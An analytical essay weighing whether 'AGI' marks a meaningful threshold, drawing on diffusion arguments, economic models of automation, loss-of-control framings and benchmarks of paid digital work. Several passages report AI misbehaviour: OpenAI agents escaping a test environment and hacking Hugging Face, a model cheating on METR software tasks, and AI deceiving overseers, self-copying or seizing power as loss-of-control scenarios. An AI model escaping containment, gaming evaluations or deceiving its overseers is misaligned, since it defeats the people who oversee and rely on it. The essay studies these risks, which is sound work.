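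The new position differs from the old one mainly in its treatment of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because a system could not remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By November 2026 measuring progress toward it was the first item on their research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers leading agents produced.

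Narayanan and Kapoor still forecast slow impact. They said in 2025 that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, since it predicts slow effects even from fast progress. This is consistent, but better models alone cannot refute it, so evidence against it would have to come from elsewhere, such as firms reorganizing in a year or two.

### The view that AGI has already arrived

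Other people reach a similar conclusion because they think AI has already become general, so there is no milestone left to wait for.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it for tasks that earlier machines could not do. Language models likewise made mistakes in simple arithmetic but could handle almost any topic, dozens of languages and instructions they had never seen before. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see this last ability, learning a task from a description or a few examples, as a real break from narrow AI. They see only gradual improvement after that, which they would record on a scorecard with many dimensions.

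They attribute sudden jumps in ability partly to how people measure it. On a test of five-digit arithmetic, small models seem to fail and large ones suddenly succeed, but a test with easier problems and partial credit shows steady progress. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) rejected their claim that AGI had arrived.

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made a similar case about stronger models in a *Nature* comment of February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that people demand more of machines than of one another, according to an account by the university's Erika Johnson. No person knows everything or works without error, and a body is not essential either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They sorted the evidence for general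 intelligence into three levels:

- adequate conversation and basic literacy
- expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They found that leading models had reached the first two. They did not require the third, which few humans reach.

The comment is persuasive about general intelligence in the everyday sense. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply, objects that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. The difference matters because a machine could be as generally intelligent as an ordinary person and still fall well short of the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders judge AI by profit, when profit is only a possible result of intelligence.

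On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how AGI would affect demand for the company's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He said it mattered more that AI was doing useful work and generating profit, and that more computing power would generate more profit. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* agrees that the milestone is nearly useless but points out that scams are profitable too. Less than two weeks after the call, Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

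### How much the label tells anyone

A label helps a decision-maker if learning that it applies changes what they should expect. On Kapoor and Narayanan's account, a hospital manager who learns that a new model is AGI still has to find out how often it makes mistakes with the hospital's own records, who is liable for those mistakes and how long staff will need to adapt, just as with the previous model.

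If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the label fails for another reason, which is that it applies to both the chatbots of 2023 and GPT-6 Astra, as "general-purpose computer" applies to both ENIAC and a phone. The label distinguishes both systems from a chess program, but hardly anyone now needs it for that. An announcement that AGI has arrived would therefore be true, but the manager would learn nothing new from it.

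But a measure of capability can be useful even if it predicts impact imperfectly, just as doctors act on tests that predict disease only moderately well. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this for narrower measures, because in 2025 they planned an early warning system to identify when agents cross the capability thresholds for major effects in particular domains. They described these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient. They object to a single threshold for all of AI, because tools may become good enough to automate most tasks in one industry many years before another.

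Talk of AGI could lead people to prepare too much for one date and too little for gradual change. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" because no government would know when the project was finished. They also doubt the value of export controls that delay China by a few months if AI's benefits take decades to spread. They would rather governments helped people adopt existing AI safely and productively. TechRadar makes the related point that criminals do not need AGI to commit fraud by cloning a relative's voice.

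This account of the word's effects is plausible, but nobody has measured them. The best example of those effects may be the AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the companies dropped without ever using.

People can also distinguish capability from impact while still talking about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, it was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents expected deployment to be very slow, though changes in a question's wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. The report advises planners to prepare for a range of futures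 instead of debating when AGI will arrive. That range includes early arrival, because some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years.

### Agents and attackers

AI agents weaken the comparison with electricity. To use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and rearrange the building, but an agent can work through the email, spreadsheets and websites that a firm already uses. It can also do some of the work of adapting the firm, such as connecting two old databases or writing instructions for staff. A new firm can organize itself around agents from the start, without having to change old habits.

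Kapoor and Narayanan said in 2025 that they were "extremely skeptical" of AI as a drop-in replacement for workers, because firms would still have to test it and fit it into their procedures. Some newer work supports them. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) distinguishes the technical difficulty of a task from its organizational difficulty, and finds that AI benchmarks mostly test technical difficulty. For example, an agent might write a flawless budget but not know which department has to approve it. However, the paper takes its categories from theories of human organizations and considers agents that join existing staff, so the categories may not fit as well in a firm made up mostly of agents.

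The diffusion argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm and outsiders set the rules. It is weaker for software companies and other businesses whose work is already digital and easy to check. Near-instant access to AI also removes one of the delays that slowed earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this but thought it had made diffusion only slightly faster.

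Cyberattacks are harder to fit into their account. Even if a bank takes ten years to adopt AI, a thief with a capable model can break into it immediately. The thief needs some skill and access to the model, but the bank does not have to reorganize anything for the attack to work. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that security measures respond to new capabilities that change the balance between attackers and defenders. Changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs and productivity.

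OpenAI acted on a capability threshold when it restricted GPT-6 Astra, so such thresholds can matter. But the threshold concerned hacking, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to act if the model had been bad at everything else.

The OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face are a more serious problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power. They argue that people decide how much power an AI has by designing the environment where it works. But a system that can break out of that environment partly determines its own power. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that the incident is a reason to build better barriers, but engineers would need to know how capable the system was to tell whether the barriers would hold.

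## The view that general capability is the real threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society slowly, because each new ability depends on other steps that machines cannot do or people will not let them do. Many people who see general capability as the decisive threshold accept this as a description of AI so far. But they think most of the slow steps would disappear once machines could do everything people do, which no earlier technology has managed. Some people who hold this view harshly criticize the AI companies, and some dislike the term "AGI".

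### The tenth task

Suppose a job, such as preparing a small company's accounts, consists of ten tasks that take an hour each. AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. A worker who used to finish one set of accounts in ten hours now finishes ten in that time. If customers order ten times as many sets, everyone keeps working. If they order only five times as many, half of the workers lose their jobs. Then AI learns the tenth task, and the accounts need no labor, no matter how many sets customers order.

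| Tasks AI does | Human hours per set of accounts | Sets one worker finishes in ten hours | Rise in demand that keeps everyone employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | None needed |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Twofold |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | Fivefold |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | Tenfold |
| 10 | 0 | No worker needed | No rise is enough |

Until the tenth task is automated, growing demand can make up for the lost hours, depending on how customers respond to lower prices. If the price falls in line with labor costs, a set of accounts costs a tenth as much as before, so orders must rise tenfold for customers to spend as much in total. If orders rise only fivefold, customers spend half as much. Once the tenth task is automated, higher spending can't restore the lost hours.

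The work that remains can also become more valuable. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains this with economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes work in which one bad step ruins the product. A worker who gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time gets the whole job right about 35 percent of the time. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, the success rate rises to 90 percent, and any improvement in the worker's own step raises it more than twice as much as before. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the same reasoning to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. They can put the hours that AI frees into the tasks that remain.

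People who still have jobs may do well until just before full automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) model a job as a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as any of those tasks needs a human. Near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises, so looking only at the pay of people in work would miss the fall in total income.

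The economist Charles Jones applies the idea to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. He calls such steps "weak links". In a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links 8/21/2026*, he says growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of them. According to a summary by the webinar series Markus' Academy, Jones and Christopher Tonetti found that AI might deliver explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay.

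Jones's work supports the claim that the last steps matter most, but it also suggests that machines will take a long time to reach them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes that prediction. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13 percent a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent. The blogger attributes the difference to disagreement over how general AI will be. Jones extrapolates from a century in which people automated one task after another, and a machine that could learn any task might break that pattern.

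### What people would earn after AGI

The accounts example assumes that AI does the tenth task for almost nothing. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, considers what happens when computing power is scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. He writes the amount of any type of work that gets done as

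X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of labor. Today α is infinite for some work, because no amount of computing will do it. AGI makes α finite for everything. That makes automation possible everywhere, but not necessarily worthwhile.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy cannot keep growing without ever more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

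He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If a fixed number of people were the only ones doing one kind, while a growing stock of computers did everything else, that work would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth moving some computers to it. People may still work alongside the machines, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Workers whose jobs computers can do still earn wages, because a computer that does an accountant's work cannot do something else at the same time. But the cost of computing caps their pay. Suppose that the computing needed to replace an hour of accounting costs $12. No employer would pay an accountant more than $12 an hour. If new data centers then made the economy a hundred times larger, the accountant would still earn about $12 an hour. Supplementary workers who keep their jobs earn less than it would cost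 to replace them, since otherwise employers would replace them. Labor's share of national income therefore falls toward zero as the economy grows, even though wages do not.

Restrepo uses estimates that the human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the higher figure, ten billion people together perform 10^28. If the world's computers reached 10^30, people would receive at most about 1 percent of national income, and he cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54. He puts existing computers at only 10^21. AGI would change how the economy values people as soon as it was invented, but computing would have to expand enormously before labor's share of income collapsed.

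Fortune reported the chapter under the headline that AGI "won't automate most jobs", because they are not worth the trouble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*). Restrepo presents this only as a possibility, and if all work were a bottleneck, machines would do some of every kind of work. The article also gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain.

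The model's results are better for workers as a group. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, proves that their total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or other scarce inputs that the AI economy also uses.

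In *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy already has a good deal of it, and many workers owe their wages to being the only ones who can do a bottleneck task. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would still be paid what they contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

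Restrepo's description of the transition comes closest to the accounts example. If computing power is plentiful and software is what limits automation, workers displaced from one task can move to another that suits their skills. Once software can do the last such task, their wages must drop to the cost of the computing that replaces them. If computing power is scarce instead, wages adjust gradually. Automating the tenth task therefore causes a sudden drop in wages only if computing power is already plentiful when the software for that task arrives.

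### A population of machines that needs nobody

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, accepts the idea of a threshold but tries to avoid the term "AGI". In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she says the term "practically begs to be watered down", since today's models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent. She prefers to ask when there will be a self-sufficient AI population. By this she means AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that support them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

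Such a population would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it and cope with problems nobody had prepared it for. A model that could only pass examinations would not qualify. The milestone also requires companies to have deployed AI throughout the supply chain, so the objection that laboratory scores are a poor guide to real-world effects does not apply to it. Cotra thinks this deployment would happen within a couple of years of AI becoming capable enough, because AI companies are eager to automate their own work.

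Cotra connects AI self-sufficiency to the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down. But systems could seize power while people still did physical work for them, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and puts the chance of one within ten at more than half. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots also need hands that can grip an object without crushing it, and bodies that do not break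 down every week.

Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary unwritten knowledge. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, even with the equipment and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her forecast depends on general capability, meaning that AI becomes good at tasks nobody trained it for.

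### Why people lose leverage

Governments and employers look after people partly because they need them. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that general AI would end that need. They criticize OpenAI for moving to lift the limits on how much of AGI's profits it can keep, but take the company's stated goal seriously.

Drago and Laine think AGI "looks a lot more like coal or oil than the plow". A government that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A "rentier state", which lives off oil or minerals, can collect its money without educating anybody. They expect governments that live off AI to have similar incentives, with the added problem that the AI could run the bureaucracy and the army.

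One reply to the common objection that people will always want human teachers is that parents may want them, but a government that gains nothing from an educated population has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without incomes cannot pay for teachers themselves. This argument is stronger than it looks because it applies to any job that depends on public money or other people's wages.

Rentier states can turn out differently, though. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and each kept the same ruler from the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and that rulers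 who spread the money because they feared revolt could stop once they had AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The examples are still consistent with the view that political institutions will decide what happens, even after people lose their economic value.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the law. Institutions stay roughly in line with what people want partly because of elections and consumer choices, and partly because they cannot run without people. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence once there are "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions".

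This makes the tenth task politically important. While AI does nine tasks out of ten, the people who do the tenth can stop all the work by striking, which gives each of them more bargaining power. They lose that power once AI does the tenth task too. Workers also supply some of the savings that pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman use "automation breakaway" for the point at which income from machines alone can pay for further automation. They define it by who finances investment, not by a level of technology, so an economy could reach it before or after AGI.

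In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, finding it implausible that people would lose control of society without a fight. Jedlička argues that these scenarios leave out political conflict and include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down. People respond to what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The expectation of a technological threshold might therefore cause a social upheaval before anyone reached the threshold.

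Kulveit and colleagues could answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people might resist. That would make resistance harder but not hopeless, especially while employers still need workers. If Jedlička is right about expectations, a name that makes clear that people may soon be unnecessary could help them act in time.

### Why loss of control depends on breadth

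Safety researchers use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. A system would need several abilities at once to cause this. It might have to plan, find weaknesses in computer networks, deceive the people watching it, and copy itself to machines its developer does not own. If it lacked one of these abilities, people might still stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that a combination of abilities would be needed, but adds that experts disagree about which abilities, at what level, would be enough.

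*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relates the risk of losing control of an AI system to the system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but not general or intelligent. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it can only drive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also includes generality as one of four parts of agency, along with autonomy, effectiveness and the complexity of a system's goals.

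The Singapore document credits its diagram of the three properties to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, so the two are not independent evidence. Aguirre opposes what the leading companies are building and calls for a halt to systems that combine all three properties until someone can show that they are secure. He would still allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties or has them only to a limited degree. In an interview summarized in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, he said, "The combination of intelligence, generality, and autonomy is something that we haven't seen before," by which he meant outside human beings.

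For Aguirre, then, "AGI" directs attention to the danger. Talk of machines that compete for today's jobs would direct it elsewhere, because a system that could escape its developer's control might not have displaced a single worker, and a system that had displaced thousands of call-center staff might be harmless in this respect. Holders of this view would also worry about using employment as an alarm. Jobs and pay could look healthy while AI did nine tasks out of ten, just before the change they fear most. (Many of them also expect general AI to speed up its own development, which would leave even less time to react.)

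The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face got out of a test environment even though they couldn't run a mine or build a chip factory. Broad capability probably matters most for whether a system could stay out of control at scale, and much less for whether it could cause one serious incident.

### Whether there is one line to cross

AI may never take over the last task in many jobs. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a physical job with specialized machines, hire a person for the rest, and expand production. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion based on costs. Each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so going from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive for many tasks. Partial automation is therefore often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run.

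Jaggedness adds to the difficulty, because an AI might master the last task of a tax accountant years before the last task of a nurse, giving each occupation its own threshold. Restrepo's model allows for this, since the wage for each skill drops separately. Thompson and colleagues argue that growth without human labor might require only that machines do some types of work, which would put the economic threshold below AGI as Restrepo defines it.

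Cotra replies that general training automates different skills together. She told Lee that models became capable of coding, conversation and essay writing "all in a mush around the same time" because companies trained them on a very broad range of material. She expects physical tasks to follow a similar path once robots become general-purpose. Her argument is plausible for office work, where the same model can serve an accountant and a lawyer, but much less certain for physical work, where somebody also has to build and maintain the robots.

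Even if there is a clear threshold, much of the harm could come before AI reaches it. In the accounts example, half of the workers lose their jobs when orders rise only fivefold, even though AI still cannot do the tenth task. In another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, most firms first hire fewer graduates and only later dismiss staff, starting with the most junior. People who never get a first job would not benefit from the chief executive still being irreplaceable. Kulveit and colleagues also think incremental advances could be enough to disempower people, without any sudden jump in ability.

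Cotra concedes that there will probably be an ambiguous period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few people are. She guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to keep them running. Rather than wait for a date, she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and measure how fast that number falls. If it reached the thousands or hundreds, she argues, an AI might need only a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

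## How well AI does paid digital work

An AI system can outcompete a person at a task well before it can do the person's whole job. A buyer cares about the total cost of an acceptable result, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the work. Researchers have built several tests of AI on paid digital work, and in February 2026 the best scores on three of them ranged from 4 to 74 percent. The tests cover different work and define success differently.

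### The cost of checking and failure

Suppose a person takes four hours to do a task at $50 an hour, which costs $200. An AI attempt costs $5, plus $25 for the person to spend half an hour checking it. If four in ten attempts fail and the person then does the task from scratch, failures add an average of $80 per task, so the expected cost is $110.

| Case | Attempt | Checking | Redoing failures | Expected cost |
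|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | None | None | None | $200 |
| AI succeeds 60% of the time, half-hour check | $5 | $25 | $80 | $110 |
| AI succeeds 30% of the time, half-hour check | $5 | $25 | $140 | $170 |
| AI succeeds 15% of the time, half-hour check | $5 | $25 | $170 | $200 |
| AI succeeds 60% of the time, three-hour check | $5 | $150 | $80 | $235 |

Suppose an AI attempt costs A, checking it costs C, having a person do the task costs H, and the AI succeeds with probability p. Trying the AI first, and giving the task to the person if it fails, costs A + C + (1 − p)H on average. This is less than H when p is greater than (A + C)/H. If the check takes half an hour, trying the AI first saves money when it succeeds more than 15 percent of the time. If the check takes three hours, the AI has to succeed more than 77.5 percent of the time, so at a 60 percent success rate it costs less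 to give the task straight to the person.

A system that usually fails can therefore still be cheaper than a person if people can spot its failures quickly. A client can judge a logo in seconds, but an accountant may need almost as long to check a set of accounts as to prepare one. The calculation leaves out mistakes that the checker misses, and counting them would favor the person. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless to whoever takes over, which favors the person too much because a bad draft can still save some work.

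### Professional work with complete instructions

OpenAI's researchers applied the same kind of formula to professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from people in 44 mostly digital occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. One is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim based on two field investigators' notes. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's and chose the better one. The work was unlabeled, but graders could sometimes guess its source because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

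In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI.

The cost results are less favorable to the models. An expert's time on the average task cost $361. GPT-5 produced its version for less than a dollar, about 1/474 of that, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to assess it, which cost $86. After Patwardhan and colleagues added the cost of redoing the tasks that GPT-5 lost, the saving was only about 15 percent. By my formula, a model needed to win about 24 percent of the time to save any money.

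 GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent, made the work more expensive than hiring the expert alone.

Two features of the data affect that estimate in opposite ways. Experts who looked again at GPT-5's losing work rated about 3 percent of it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GPT-5 saved about $54 a task, and if checkers missed every catastrophe, an average loss of about $3,000 each would cancel the saving. But the experts rated only about 29 percent of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as usable or even better than the human version. A buyer who accepted anything usable would have been satisfied about 80 percent of the time, and the expected cost would have fallen from $307 to about $150. An AI needs only an acceptable result to out-compete an expert, so a test that counts wins over experts can understate the competition.

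GDPval also makes the work easier than it usually is in an office by providing full instructions and the necessary files with each task. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The tasks also exclude anything that depends on conversations with colleagues or on extensive unwritten knowledge.

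### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists mostly of projects that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects, including product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

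In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were poor, and more than a third were incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the November 10 leaderboard with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

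Some of this rise may come from better working conditions. At first the agents had an hour and $30 per project, with little of the relevant software installed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Customers could give agents the same advantages, so the later scores are a better guide to how well agents can compete for paid work, but the rise in scores exaggerates how fast the models themselves improved.

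The Center for AI Safety says the best score on the index is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that a percentage cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100. The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

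Whether an AI agent is cheaper than a human depends on the project's price and the agent's spending as well as its success rate. If an agent spent the full $150 allowed on a $200 project, it would have to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to save the client money, even with free checking. On a $633 project it would need to succeed only about 24 percent of the time. Agents may spend less than the limit, which would lower these thresholds. If AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, it has a clear advantage on the expensive ones.

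### Why the scores disagree

In February 2026, the best score was 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The type of work in each benchmark explains this gap better than the tidiness of GDPval's instructions does. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans toward images, video and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. Brand and Burnham note that both benchmarks provide all the necessary information and no irrelevant files. They think this is more realistic for freelance projects, which come with less background than office work.

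A third test suggests that cluttered files make tasks harder for AI. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives an agent a two-hour task in banking, consulting or corporate law, along with a file system full of duplicates and unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30 percent, although the tasks take people much less time than GDPval's. Mercor's experts also refined the tasks to make them hard for AI, so clutter is probably only part of the reason for the low score.

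The two tests also use different standards. GDPval's graders choose the work they prefer, so a model can lose with work a client would have paid for. The Remote Labor Index uses a client's point of view, but the AI's work must still satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Neither test measures how many clients would accept a somewhat worse animation for a tenth of the price.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) mostly leaves out the cost of checking AI's work, which GDPval includes. The index calculates how much less the whole set of projects would cost if buyers used AI wherever it succeeded, but it doesn't count the cost of failed attempts or of finding out which ones failed. Its evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, but they could compare it with a freelancer's finished version, which a client who hired an AI instead wouldn't have.

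### Longer tasks

METR measures how long a task AI can complete, using mostly software tasks. It times skilled people on each task and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not measure how long the agent works. METR calculates the human time using only people who finished the task, according to a review on emptysqua.re.

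GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth has sped up to about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 several times. Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more.

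AI can save money on long tasks even if it succeeds only half the time. A 12-hour task costs $600 at $50 an hour. If an AI attempt costs $20 and a person takes two hours to check it, using AI is cheaper on average at any success rate above 20 percent. At 50 percent, the expected cost is $420, including the cost of a person redoing the task when the AI fails.

Work that passes a test is not always good enough, though. The people who maintain software projects rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a common programming benchmark. They objected to problems with code quality and the project's conventions. In the first example, rejecting half of the successful attempts would cut the success rate from 60 to 30 percent and raise the expected cost from $110 to $170. The AI would still be cheaper than the person, but the saving would fall by two-thirds.

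Some AI models cheat on tasks, so a buyer has to check their work for tricks as well as mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

Time horizons also don't apply to other digital work. The Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, expecting AI to fail more often on longer ones. The three models it tested in July did about equally well at every length, or slightly better on the longer projects. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

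### Using a computer in an office

Many office jobs involve moving information between programs more than producing documents. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes three tests of this kind of work.

| Test | Work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
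| AutomationBench | Business workflows with several steps | 41.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% |

In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol. Astra did better than the other models, but none of these results includes a human score, so it is unclear whether Astra is better than an office worker. Each score is also the model's best at any setting, whereas a business would have to choose one setting and pay for it.

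A model's score on AutomationBench can depend heavily on who runs the test. OpenAI gives Sol 18.1 percent. Wade Foster of Zapier, which made the benchmark, gives Sol 28.8 percent in a post that eChai Ventures reproduces. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, on which Sol scored 60 percent and Astra 69 percent. All three rank Astra above Sol, but a manager deciding whether to automate a workflow also needs to know how often it will succeed.

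Artificial Analysis also found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on its adaptation of GDPval, which means Astra would win about 44 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Astra averaged 24 steps per task, about half as many as Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work. On a different test with multi-week projects and thousands of source files, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse.

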